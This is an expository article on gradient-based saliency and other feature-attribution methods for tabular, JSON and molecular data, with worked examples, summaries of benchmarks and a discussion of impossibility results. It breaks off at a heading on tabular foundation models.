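# Gradient saliency for tables, JSON and other structured data

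## How gradient saliency works on images, and what structured data lack

Absolute-gradient saliency explains one prediction of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. It scores each part of the input by the absolute value of a derivative, which measures how fast the classifier's output for a class changes when that part changes slightly. A high score means the output is sensitive to that part near this input. The method is one kind of attribution, which means assigning importance scores to the parts of an input for one prediction.

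Gradient saliency became well known through image classifiers, where the input is a grid of pixels and the scores form an image of the same size, called a saliency map. But many classifiers work on table rows, log files, molecules or whole databases. These classifiers also have derivatives, as long as they are smooth functions of numbers, but it is less clear which variables to differentiate with respect to and how to check whether the resulting scores are right.

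### From class score to saliency map

Before an image classifier gives out probabilities, it computes one unrestricted number per class, the class score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the easy case in which the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of pixel values:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written out as one long list of numbers, $w_c$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b_c$ is a constant. The magnitude of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. The score of a deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

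$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights are now derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and they hold only near $I_0$, so a different image has different ones. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all of them in one backward pass from the class score to the pixels. A saliency map holds the network fixed and uses derivatives with respect to the image, whereas training uses derivatives with respect to the network's own weights.

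A colour pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and therefore has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each and kept the largest, so that the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ gets the score

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

with $k$ running over the three colour channels. A rule that turns several derivatives into one score is a reduction, and for images this one is a minor detail. The absolute value throws away the sign, so the map does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

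For example, the score $S = 0.5x_1 - 2x_2 + 1.2x_3 + 0.1$ equals 2.1 for the record $(8, 1, 0)$. The gradient, the list of all derivatives, is $(0.5, -2, 1.2)$. Ranking the inputs by absolute value puts $x_2$ first, $x_3$ second and $x_1$ last. This ranking is correct for sensitivity, since adding 0.1 to $x_2$ lowers the score by 0.2, while adding 0.1 to $x_1$ raises it by only 0.05. But it poorly reflects how much each input contributed to the 2.1, because $x_3$ ranks above $x_1$ even though $x_1$ contributed 4 points and $x_3$ contributed none.

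Why differentiate the class score and leave the probability alone? Simonyan and colleagues gave their reason in connection with another technique in the same paper, which generates an artificial image that maximises a class. A program can raise the probability of a class by pushing down the scores of the other classes, and they wanted it to concentrate on the class in question. They tried the probability as well and found the pictures visually weak. Their saliency maps use the same class score, and the argument carries over. If $P_c$ is the probability of class $c$, then

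$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The sum includes every rival class, so a pixel can score high for "dog" merely because it lowers the score for "cat". The expression also shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes certain.

### The localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object. This was a conjecture, since a classifier that recognised boats by the water around them would have its large derivatives on the water. They tested it on the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, an image-recognition contest, where a program had to name an object and draw a box around it. Their network had learned from 1.2 million images with class labels but no boxes.

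The procedure sampled the object's colours from pixels in the top 5 per cent of saliency and the background's colours from pixels in the bottom 30 per cent. A segmentation program called GraphCut then used these colours to separate foreground from background, and the procedure drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. With five guesses allowed per image, the error was 46.4 per cent. The contest winner, which did learn from boxes, had an error of 29.9 per cent. The group's entry from the year before, also trained with boxes, had an error of 50.0 per cent on the same data.

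So the maps contained information about the object's position. It is harder to say how much the derivatives contributed to the result, because Simonyan and colleagues also used GraphCut and reported no score for the maps alone. They added GraphCut because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a face without the body. This step also relied on a property of photographs, where neighbouring pixels of similar colour usually belong to the same object.

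### Earlier uses, mostly on tables

Simonyan and colleagues credited a similar technique to an earlier paper by Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), whose main application was chemistry, though it also used images of handwritten digits. Baehrens and colleagues defined the explanation of a two-class prediction as the gradient of the probability of the positive class, $\nabla p(x)$, and kept its sign. One of their examples was the Iris data, a small table of 150 flowers with four measurements each. The gradients gave opposite reasons why two species were not *Iris versicolor*: *Iris setosa* has smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* has larger ones.

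The chemical experiment used 6,512 compounds with laboratory results on whether each causes mutations in DNA. Baehrens and colleagues described each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a Gaussian process classifier (a smooth statistical model that outputs probabilities) on 2,000 of the compounds, and computed gradients for the other 4,512. Chemists already knew ten of the substructures as toxicophores, groups that make a compound mutagenic, and nine of these had positive gradients. All five substructures known to cancel such effects had negative gradients. When the researchers ranked all 142 features by average gradient, the nine toxicophores had a mean rank of 19 and the five protective groups a mean rank of 138. The tenth toxicophore, which ranked 81st, appeared in very few compounds.

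These are averages over thousands of molecules, so they could be right even if many individual explanations were wrong. The results for epoxides, a type of ring with one oxygen atom, partly address this concern. Epoxides usually make a molecule mutagenic, but chemists have known since 1983 that they don't have this effect in steroids. The gradients for epoxide were positive in almost all the non-steroids that contained one and just below zero in almost all the steroids that did, a difference that a global ranking of features could not have shown.

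Sensitivity analysis of small neural networks is older still. In *NEURAL NETS TELL WHY*, a programmers' magazine article from the early 1990s, Klimasauskas explained individual outputs without calculus. His program adds a small amount to one input, runs the network, subtracts the same amount, runs it again, and divides the difference in output by the difference in input. His example is an invented credit application with an output of 0.3, where anything under 0.5 means refusal. A 10 per cent rise in income lifts the output to 0.60, a 10 per cent cut in expenses lifts it to 0.40, and a switch from renting to owning a home lifts it to 0.31. Klimasauskas asked which input the applicant would have to change least to get a different answer, and Simonyan and colleagues later described salient pixels in nearly the same terms. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, so nudging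 each one up and down would take 240,000 runs of the network, whereas the gradient method needs only a single backward pass.

Other work of that decade used derivatives to choose columns for a whole dataset. Sumrell (1996), in *An Investigation of Preliminary Feature Screening Using Signal-to-Noise Ratios*, described Ruck's saliency, which sums the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to one feature, over all the training examples and over a series of values across the feature's range. Researchers added a column of pure noise to the data and dropped any feature whose saliency was not clearly higher than that of the noise. A survey, *Feature saliency measures* (1997), described two established approaches, the "derivative-based philosophy" and measuring the size of a feature's weights. *NeuralSens* (2020), which describes a software package for sensitivity analysis, cites papers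 from 1995 onwards on partial derivatives of neural networks.

These lines of work were poorly connected. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, proposed derivatives as a general method for interpreting models and wrote that he could find no earlier examples of this use.

### Methods that serve as comparisons

Researchers usually compare absolute gradients with methods that try to divide the output among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the main ones in a common notation. Most need a baseline, which is a reference input $x'$ that represents the absence of information, such as all zeros or the average record.

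Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input, or by its difference from a baseline:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} \qquad \text{or} \qquad (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that multiplying the gradient by the input drew attention when researchers saw that an existing method, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, gives the same result up to a scaling factor.

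Integrated gradients replaces the derivative at the input by the average derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up exactly to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with about 20 to 300 steps, each requiring a backward pass.

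Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Features enter the input one at a time in random order, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it enters. The number of evaluations needed for an exact computation doubles with each added feature, so beyond about 20 features most methods estimate the values by sampling.

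Banzhaf values also average the change in output from adding a feature to a subset of the others. They weight every subset equally, whereas Shapley values weight every order of adding the features equally. Banzhaf values don't necessarily add up to the total change in output.

For the weighted sum in the earlier example, with a baseline of zeros, all four methods give $(4, -2, 0)$ and so rank $x_1$ first. They differ when inputs interact. With the same baseline, the output of $S = x_1x_2x_3$ at the point $(1, 1, 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 only when all three inputs are present. Gradient times input gives each input 1, for a total of 3. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input $1/3$. The Banzhaf value of each input is $1/4$, because only one of the four subsets of the other two inputs contains both.

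Changing the baseline changes the answer again. Integrated gradients assigns the entire attribution to $x_3$ when the baseline is $(1, 1, 0)$, because only $x_3$ changes. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a product of two inputs and argue that both answers are valid because they address different questions. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A disagreement between absolute gradients and Shapley values therefore doesn't by itself show that either is wrong.

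### Tables, JSON and the numbers behind them

In a table, each row is a record and each column holds one kind of value. A named value in a record, such as the income in one applicant's row, is a field. Many records do not fit in a single row. A shop's database keeps customers in one table, purchases in another and the items of each purchase in a third, and the number of linked rows differs from customer to customer.

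JSON is a text format for such nested records, in wide use for exchanging data between programs. Pevný, Lisý and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data*, describe a JSON record as a tree with three kinds of node. A dictionary holds pairs of a key and a value, a list holds any number of items of the same structure, and an atomic node holds a single value such as a number, a string of text or true/false. In this invented record of a device on a network, the whole is a dictionary, `services` is a list of two smaller dictionaries, and the rest are single values:

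```
{"manufacturer": "Acme",
 "uptime_hours": 412.5,
 "services": [{"port": 80,   "protocol": "tcp"},
              {"port": 5353, "protocol": "udp"}]}
```

A neural network calculates with numbers, so words like "tcp" must first be converted to numbers. One-hot encoding writes a category as a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. With three possible protocols, "tcp" might become $(1, 0, 0)$ and "udp" $(0, 1, 0)$. An embedding is a vector of decimal numbers that the network learns for each category during training. Networks can also learn embeddings for parts of a structure, such as an atom in a molecule or a whole branch of a JSON tree.

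A field represented by an embedding has one derivative for each number in the embedding. Hechtlinger trained a film review classifier with 50-number word embeddings, so each word had 50 derivatives. He ranked the words by the length of the vector formed by these derivatives. For images, Simonyan and colleagues had to reduce three similar numbers per pixel to one. For structured data, the reduction may cover dozens of numbers with no individual meaning, and different reductions can produce different rankings.

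### What pixels provide

Ranking pixels by their derivatives assumes that a change of one unit means the same thing for every pixel. This holds for images because every pixel records brightness on the same scale. A row with income in euros and age in years has no common scale, so the derivative for each column depends on the unit chosen for it. Baehrens and colleagues handled this by rescaling each of their 142 counts by its mean and variance. Klimasauskas had noticed the same problem and advised varying the raw data, before any preprocessing.

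A derivative also describes the effect of an infinitesimal change. An image is still an image if its pixels become slightly brighter, but a person cannot own a home to a slightly greater degree, and a molecule cannot gain a hundredth of an epoxide ring. The network still accepts fractional values, so the derivative can be computed, but it describes the model's behaviour at inputs that never occur.

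Cropped and resized images also share a grid. Every image has a pixel at row 10, column 20, and neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of the scene. JSON records have lists of different lengths and keys that appear in only some records. The order of items in a list is often irrelevant, as Pevný and colleagues point out, and converting such a record to a fixed-size matrix loses the information in its structure. JSON records also have no equivalent of the colour continuity that let GraphCut extend a patchy map to cover a whole object.

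Finally, people can look at a heatmap of an image and see at once which areas stand out, which Wang and colleagues count as a strength of attribution for images. Few people could do that with a list of 142 scores. This is a real loss for structured data, but it is easy to overrate, because a map can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey recount an experiment on guided backpropagation, a variant that alters the backward pass to get cleaner pictures. When the experimenters replaced the network's weights with random values, the maps looked much the same as before.

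Different kinds of structured data lack different things:

| Kind of data | Common unit | Small changes | Fixed layout | Readable at a glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric columns | No, each column has its own | Yes, except for counts | Yes | No |
| Categorical symbols, such as DNA letters | Yes, after one-hot encoding | No | Yes, for sequences of one length | Partly, by specialists |
| A record written as text | Yes, embeddings of equal length | No | No, a longer value shifts what follows | Partly, as highlighted words |
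| Molecular graph | No, atoms and bonds differ in kind | No | No, atoms have no natural order | Partly, on a structural drawing |
| JSON device record | No | Numbers only | No, lists vary in length | Only if short |
| Malware report | No | Numbers only | No, and many fields are absent | No, one can reach hundreds of megabytes |
| Linked database tables | No | Numeric columns only | No, the number of linked rows varies | No |

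Gradient saliency requires a model with a useful derivative, whether the input is an image or a table. This excludes ordinary ensembles of decision trees, which are common on tabular data. A decision tree checks a record against a series of conditions, such as whether income exceeds 30,000, and returns a constant stored at the end of the path. A tiny change in income almost never alters the path, so the derivative is zero, and exactly at the threshold it does not exist. Summing hundreds of trees does not change this. The "gradient" in gradient-boosted trees refers to how they are trained. For these models, Sarpong and Commey point to TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values exactly from the structure of the trees, and to KernelSHAP, which estimates them for any model by running it on altered inputs.

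Baehrens and colleagues worked around this problem in their Iris flower example. Their classifier assigned each flower by a vote among its four nearest neighbours in the data, which changes in jumps, as a tree's output does. They fitted a smooth model to the classifier's decisions, matching all but about 3 per cent of them, and differentiated that model instead. The resulting scores describe the smooth model, and two models that agree on nearly every label can still have quite different slopes.

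## Numeric columns: units, flat regions and tests with known answers

Numeric columns resemble pixels more closely than any other structured data, but they lack a common unit.

### The ranking depends on the unit

Suppose a lender's classifier sends some loan applications to a human reviewer, and its class score for "review" is

$$S = 0.00004 \times \text{income in dollars} + 0.3 \times \text{late payments}$$

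The derivatives are 0.00004 and 0.3, so late payments rank first by a factor of 7,500. If the lender records income in tens of thousands of dollars instead, the weight on income must become 0.4 to keep every applicant's score the same. Income then ranks first, with 0.4 against 0.3.

In general, if $u = x/c$ is the same quantity in a unit $c$ times as large, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial u} = c\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

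A large enough $c$ puts any column with a non-zero derivative at the top of the ranking. Both rankings of the loan columns are calculated correctly. When income is in dollars, the ranking compares the effect of one more dollar of income with that of one more late payment, and a dollar is a very small change in income.

The usual remedy is standardisation, which subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely the values spread around the mean:

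$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial z} = \sigma\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

If the standard deviation $\sigma$ is \$30,000 for income and 1.2 for late payments, the derivatives become 1.2 and 0.36, and income ranks first whichever unit the lender uses. The input gradients of a network trained on standardised columns are already in this form. Dividing them by $\sigma$ converts them to derivatives per dollar or per payment.

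A derivative per standard deviation is still a slope at one point, so it gives the effect of moving the column a whole standard deviation only for a straight-line model. It also depends on the sample. A lender whose customers' incomes have a standard deviation of \$5,000 would get 0.2 for income and 0.36 for late payments from the same classifier, so late payments would rank first again. A single data error can also have a large effect. If one of 10,000 applicants has an income mistyped as \$30 million, the standard deviation of income rises from \$30,000 to roughly \$300,000, and the saliency of income rises with it from 1.2 to 12.

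Standardisation also doesn't make the changes equally realistic. Most people have no late payments and nobody can have 1.2, whereas incomes often differ by \$30,000. For a one-hot column, the standard deviation depends only on how common the category is.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input doesn't depend on the column's unit. For an applicant with an income of \$50,000, the product is $0.00004 \times 50{,}000 = 2$ when income is measured in dollars and $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ when it is measured in tens of thousands of dollars, because a larger unit shrinks the value and enlarges the derivative by the same factor. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) compared this to how people debug linear models, which is by looking at the products of coefficients and feature values. For a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficients.

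The product of the derivative and the value depends on where the scale has its zero. If a score rises by 0.02 for each year of age, a 40-year-old gets 0.8 for age. If the table holds the year of birth instead, the same person in 2026 has the value 1986 and a derivative of −0.02, and the product is −39.7. Replacing the value with its difference from a baseline solves this, provided the baseline goes through the same conversion. Integrated gradients also multiplies by this difference, so changing the unit or the origin doesn't change its scores.

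The baseline then affects the ranking, as the unit did before. For the applicant with \$50,000 and two late payments, a baseline of zero for both columns gives income 2.0 and late payments 0.6. If the baseline is instead an average applicant with \$60,000 and 0.5 late payments, income gets −0.4 and late payments get 0.45, so late payments rank slightly higher by magnitude. With this baseline, an applicant with the average income would get zero for income, however steeply the score depends on it.

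Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline for which the prediction is close to zero, such as a black image for object recognition, but tables have no obvious equivalent. Sarpong and Commey add a record drawn from the training data to the two usual choices, all zeros and the average record. In a standardised table the average record is all zeros, so software that defaults to zeros compares each person with the average record, even if the user meant the zeros to represent "no information". The absolute gradient needs no baseline, which is an advantage when there is no good reason to prefer one.

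### Flat regions

Saturation affects absolute gradients even when the columns share a unit. Consider a network with two inputs and the score

$$S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. At the record $(1, 1)$ the expression in brackets is −1, so the ReLU returns 0 and the score is 1. Small changes to either input keep the expression negative, and both derivatives are therefore zero. Yet setting both inputs to zero takes the score from 1 to 0.

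The inputs are redundant here. The score is still 1 at $(0, 1)$ and at $(1, 0)$, so removing them one at a time would not reveal their importance either.

Sundararajan and colleagues used a single-input version of this example to argue that gradients violate an axiom they call sensitivity. Under this axiom, if a record and its baseline differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature must have a non-zero attribution. Whether violating the axiom is a fault depends on the question being asked. The zeros correctly describe the effect of small changes at $(1, 1)$, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that these columns played no part in the decision.

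Gradient times input does not help, because a zero gradient makes the product zero whatever the input is. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) makes this point with the single-input example. Integrated gradients helps because it also uses the gradients between the baseline and the record. Along the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the inputs are $(\alpha, \alpha)$, and each derivative is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. Each derivative therefore averages 0.5, which is the score each input gets, and the two scores add up to the full change of 1.

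This also depends on the baseline. If the average record were $(0.6, 0.6)$, the whole path from there to $(1, 1)$ would be flat, and integrated gradients would also return two zeros. The zeros are consistent, since both records score 1 and there is no difference to divide between the columns, but they don't explain why the score is 1, which the user may have wanted to know.

Exact zeros are an extreme case. Some networks use a "leaky" ReLU, which has a small slope below zero. With a slope of 0.2, both derivatives at $(1, 1)$ would be 0.2, one fifth of their value on the steep side. Preprocessing can also create flat regions. If a program replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself, the derivative for those values is zero.

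| Method | Change of unit | Change of zero point | Flat region around the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient, raw columns | Score changes | No effect | Zero |
| Absolute gradient, standardised columns | No effect | No effect | Zero |
| Gradient times input | No effect | Score changes | Zero |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | No effect | No effect | Zero |
| Integrated gradients | No effect | No effect | Non-zero if the path crosses a slope |

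### Finding two relevant columns among 2,048

Testing how well these methods find the right columns is hard on real data, because nobody knows which columns a network ought to rely on. Two benchmarks therefore use synthetic tables, where the experimenters chose the rule that produces the labels.

In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) tested saliency and 19 other ways to rank features on five datasets of 1,000 records. In RING, a record is positive if its first two features, read as coordinates, lie on a ring. In XOR, it is positive if exactly one of the two features is above 0.5. RING+XOR combines the two rules on four features, and RING+XOR+SUM adds a noisy sum of two more. The researchers added random features to these relevant ones, up to a total of 2,048. All features in these four datasets are uniform between 0 and 1,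 so they have equal variance and the problem of units does not arise. The fifth dataset, DAG, comes from a simulated causal network with seven features that influence the label and many others that merely correlate with it.

The neural network had two hidden layers of 16 units with leaky ReLUs. For each attribution method, Passemiers and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over the held-out records of a six-fold cross-validation to get one ranking of the columns. They then counted how many of the $p$ relevant features were among the top $p$. The table gives the percentages, averaged over all dataset sizes, from no random features to 2,048 columns. They did not report the figures for a random order, which follow from simple arithmetic.

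| Ranking | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 | – |
| Absolute gradient | 25.8 | 53.8 | 35.0 | 56.1 | 14.3 |
| Gradient times input | 26.5 | 54.5 | 35.8 | 55.8 | 19.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.2 | 53.0 | 35.4 | 55.3 | 14.3 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 23.5 | 52.3 | 35.4 | 55.3 | 16.7 |
| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |

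A random order scores as high as 18 per cent because the average includes the table with no random features, where every ranking is right. The absolute gradient was therefore only slightly better than chance on RING. A random forest, a large set of decision trees with its own measure of feature importance, found both relevant columns every time, even among 2,048 columns.

Most of this gap can't be blamed on the gradient. On RING, every model except the random forest predicted at close to chance level with more than 32 features. There is no reason to expect a network that has not learned the ring to have large derivatives for the two relevant columns, so a faithful explanation of it would look random too. Passemiers and colleagues make the same caveat, and add that some of their networks may have overfitted or underfitted.

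The comparison between attribution methods is fairer, since they all explained networks of the same design. The differences are tiny. Even on DAG, where gradient times input appears to lead, it found eight correct features against six, out of 42 (seven features in each of six folds). When the features had equal variances and scores were averaged over many records, the plain absolute gradient did as well as integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values. But the averages are a poor guide to single records. A smooth version of the XOR rule is the product $S = -x_1 x_2$, with both features centred on zero. The derivative for $x_1$ is $-x_2$, so each feature's absolute gradient is the other feature's absolute value. Averaging over all records evens this out, but in the single record $(0.4, 0.01)$, $x_1$ gets a score of 0.01 and $x_2$ gets 0.4.

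### Scores for single records

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five methods for explaining single records. Gradient times input was the closest of these to the plain absolute gradient, which the paper did not test. Katakam's own method performed best overall.

Each synthetic table had 5,000 records, 20 standardised features and three classes, with a formula for each class score. The class with the highest score, after some added noise, became the label. In the linear task, each class score is a weighted sum of the first five features. In the sparse nonlinear task the scores are

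$$s_0 = \sin x_0 + x_1^2, \qquad s_1 = x_2x_3 + x_4, \qquad s_2 = \cos(x_0 + x_1) + x_3^2$$

The interaction task uses six features, mostly through products, as in $x_0x_1 + x_2$. The other features are noise. Katakam trained a network with four hidden layers for each task, and the networks reached test accuracies of 92.1, 85.1 and 84.0 per cent.

Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, is a variant of gradient times input that filters the gradient first. It computes the gradient $g_i$ for each of the $n$ training records and averages the products of every pair of derivatives into a matrix:

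$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} g_i g_i^{T}$$

The main directions of this matrix are the combinations of columns along which the score changes across many records. The method keeps the directions whose strength is more than 1 per cent of the strongest and multiplies the new record's gradient by the reduced matrix $M_K$. It then multiplies each feature's result by that feature's difference from the training mean. This removes slopes that appear in only a few records, on the assumption that they are noise. It could also remove the saliency score of a column that matters for only a few people.

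The other methods were integrated gradients, SHAP (a family of programs that estimate Shapley values) and LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of the record. Katakam measured three things on the correctly classified test records. Rank correlation compares a method's ranking of the features with the true ranking, and is 1 for a perfect match. Top-$k$ precision is the share of the true top five or six features that the method also ranks in its top five or six. Noise share is the share of the total attribution that goes to the noise features, so lower is better. Each cell lists the three values in this order.

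| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 / 0.895 / 0.066 | 0.516 / 0.514 / 0.244 | 0.534 / 0.521 / 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 / 0.801 / 0.160 | 0.511 / 0.515 / 0.409 | 0.466 / 0.478 / 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 / 0.915 / 0.172 | 0.358 / 0.423 / 0.619 | 0.230 / 0.367 / 0.629 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 / 0.685 / 0.245 | 0.403 / 0.441 / 0.453 | 0.432 / 0.463 / 0.526 |
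| Gradient times input | 0.521 / 0.643 / 0.299 | 0.400 / 0.440 / 0.461 | 0.431 / 0.467 / 0.536 |

Gradient times input came last on the linear task, which should be the easiest, and gave 30 per cent of its attribution to columns unrelated to the label. Spreading the attribution evenly over all 20 columns would have given them 75 per cent. These noise columns vary about as much as the others, so the misplaced attribution must come from the gradients rather than from multiplying by the input. The plain absolute gradient would probably have a similar problem. On the two nonlinear tasks, integrated gradients was hardly better than gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was not the main source of error there.

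The advantage of gradients is speed. On a test set of 1,000 records, gradient times input took 0.01 seconds, AGOP-IxG up to 0.1, integrated gradients 2, LIME 15 and SHAP 33.

There are two reasons to be careful with the accuracy figures. First, on the nonlinear tasks, Katakam computed the ground truth by applying gradient times input to the true formulas. SHAP measures a different quantity, so even a perfect SHAP calculation would not match this target exactly. Second, training determines only the differences between class scores, because adding the same function of the inputs to all three scores leaves every probability unchanged. A network can therefore classify perfectly and still have class scores whose gradients differ from those of the formulas.

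The low figures on the nonlinear tasks may also come from how the ground truth is defined. If it follows the score of the record's own class, as in the linear task, only two or three features in the sparse task have a non-zero true value, so the "true top five" has to include some arbitrary zeros. A method that put three relevant features in the right order and the other 17 in random order would have a rank correlation of only about 0.62. Compared with that, 0.516 is much better than it looks, though it is still the best of five.

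### Removing columns and retraining

Real tables have no known answers, so Katakam tested rankings on them indirectly. If a ranking is right, deleting its top columns should damage the classifier more than deleting others. Blanking the columns in a trained network tests this poorly. The output may drop only because the network has never seen such inputs, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out for pixels. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tests therefore train a new network on the reduced data.

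Katakam ranked the columns by each method's average score over the training records, replaced the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent with their training means, retrained the network and measured its test accuracy. Katakam then calculated the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of columns replaced. A smaller area means that accuracy fell faster, so the ranking was better.

| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
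|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

Adult Income has 45,222 usable records and 104 columns, counting one-hot columns. Credit Card Default has 30,000 records and 23 columns. The methods perform almost equally well on both datasets. Gradient times input, which is among the weakest methods on the synthetic tasks, ranks second on Adult Income and last on Credit Card Default. Katakam's own method ranks last on Adult Income.

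Katakam concludes that all five methods identify comparably important features, but the test may also be too insensitive to distinguish them. Since the curve covers removals from 0 to 50 per cent, dividing the area by 0.5 gives the average accuracy. On Adult Income this is between 78.8 and 80.1 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent for the original network, so even a good ranking could lower accuracy only slightly. With four of the methods, accuracy rose to about 82 per cent after the first removals. Katakam attributes this to correlated columns, which the retrained network could use in place of the removed ones. A column that is essential to the original network can therefore appear unimportant in this test. Because the method averages the scores first, the test also cannot show whether any single explanation is right.

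### What the impossibility theorems cover

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the change in output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this apparent advantage over the plain gradient has a drawback. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its attributions for each model.

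The theorem is about using an attribution to infer how the model behaves, for example whether raising a feature a little would raise or lower the output. For a class of models that is flexible enough, which neural networks easily are, complete and linear methods can do no better at this than random guessing. With a single feature the reason is easy to see. Let the baseline be 0 and the record be 1, and compare these two models:

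$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the record, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for each. But at the record $f$ has slope 1 and $g$ has slope −2, so the attribution doesn't show which way the output would move if the feature increased slightly. With more features, more such pairs are possible.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. In the example, the gradients are 1 and −2, which give the right answer for both models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient succeeds at this kind of task for small enough changes, in cases where SHAP and integrated gradients may fail. The absolute gradients, 1 and 2, correctly show that $g$ is more sensitive, but without the sign they can't show that $g$ is falling.

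The restriction to "small enough" changes is also serious. At the record $(1, 1)$ in the saturated example, the gradient correctly predicts that the output won't change if both inputs drop by 0.4, but the output does change if they drop by 0.6. The derivative doesn't show where the flat region ends. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on altered records to get the answer directly. Klimasauskas's program worked in much the same way, and this takes very little computation for a table with 20 columns.

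Sarpong and Commey summarise this work as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Their summary is broader than the theorem, which covers complete and linear methods but not gradients. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that these methods can fail for some models in the class, but not how often they fail for the models people train.

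Another impossibility claim does apply to gradients. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when columns are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a multiple of another, no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to the model and stable. Suppose a table has annual income and monthly income. After standardisation the two columns are identical, so $S = z_1$, $S = z_2$ and $S = 100z_1 - 99z_2$ give every applicant the same score. Their absolute gradients are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(100, 99)$. Each is correct for its own model, and training could produce any of the three models. A ranking that stayed the same across all three would be wrong for at least one. Averaging over several trained networks would give a steadier ranking, but it would no longer describe the network that made the decision.

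Gradients can also highlight columns that are unrelated to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews work on these suppressor variables. Suppose a network has to flag trucks carrying too much cargo, given each truck's total weight and empty weight. The right score is the total weight minus the empty weight, so the absolute gradient is 1 for both columns. But if large and small trucks carry similar loads, the empty weight alone doesn't help predict the cargo. The network uses it only to subtract the truck's own weight from the total. In linear models, gradient scores are the coefficients, so they always assign importance to such columns. The review reports that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients do too. These scores correctly show which columns the model uses, but they are misleading as a guide to which columns are associated with overloading.

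### Tabular foundation models

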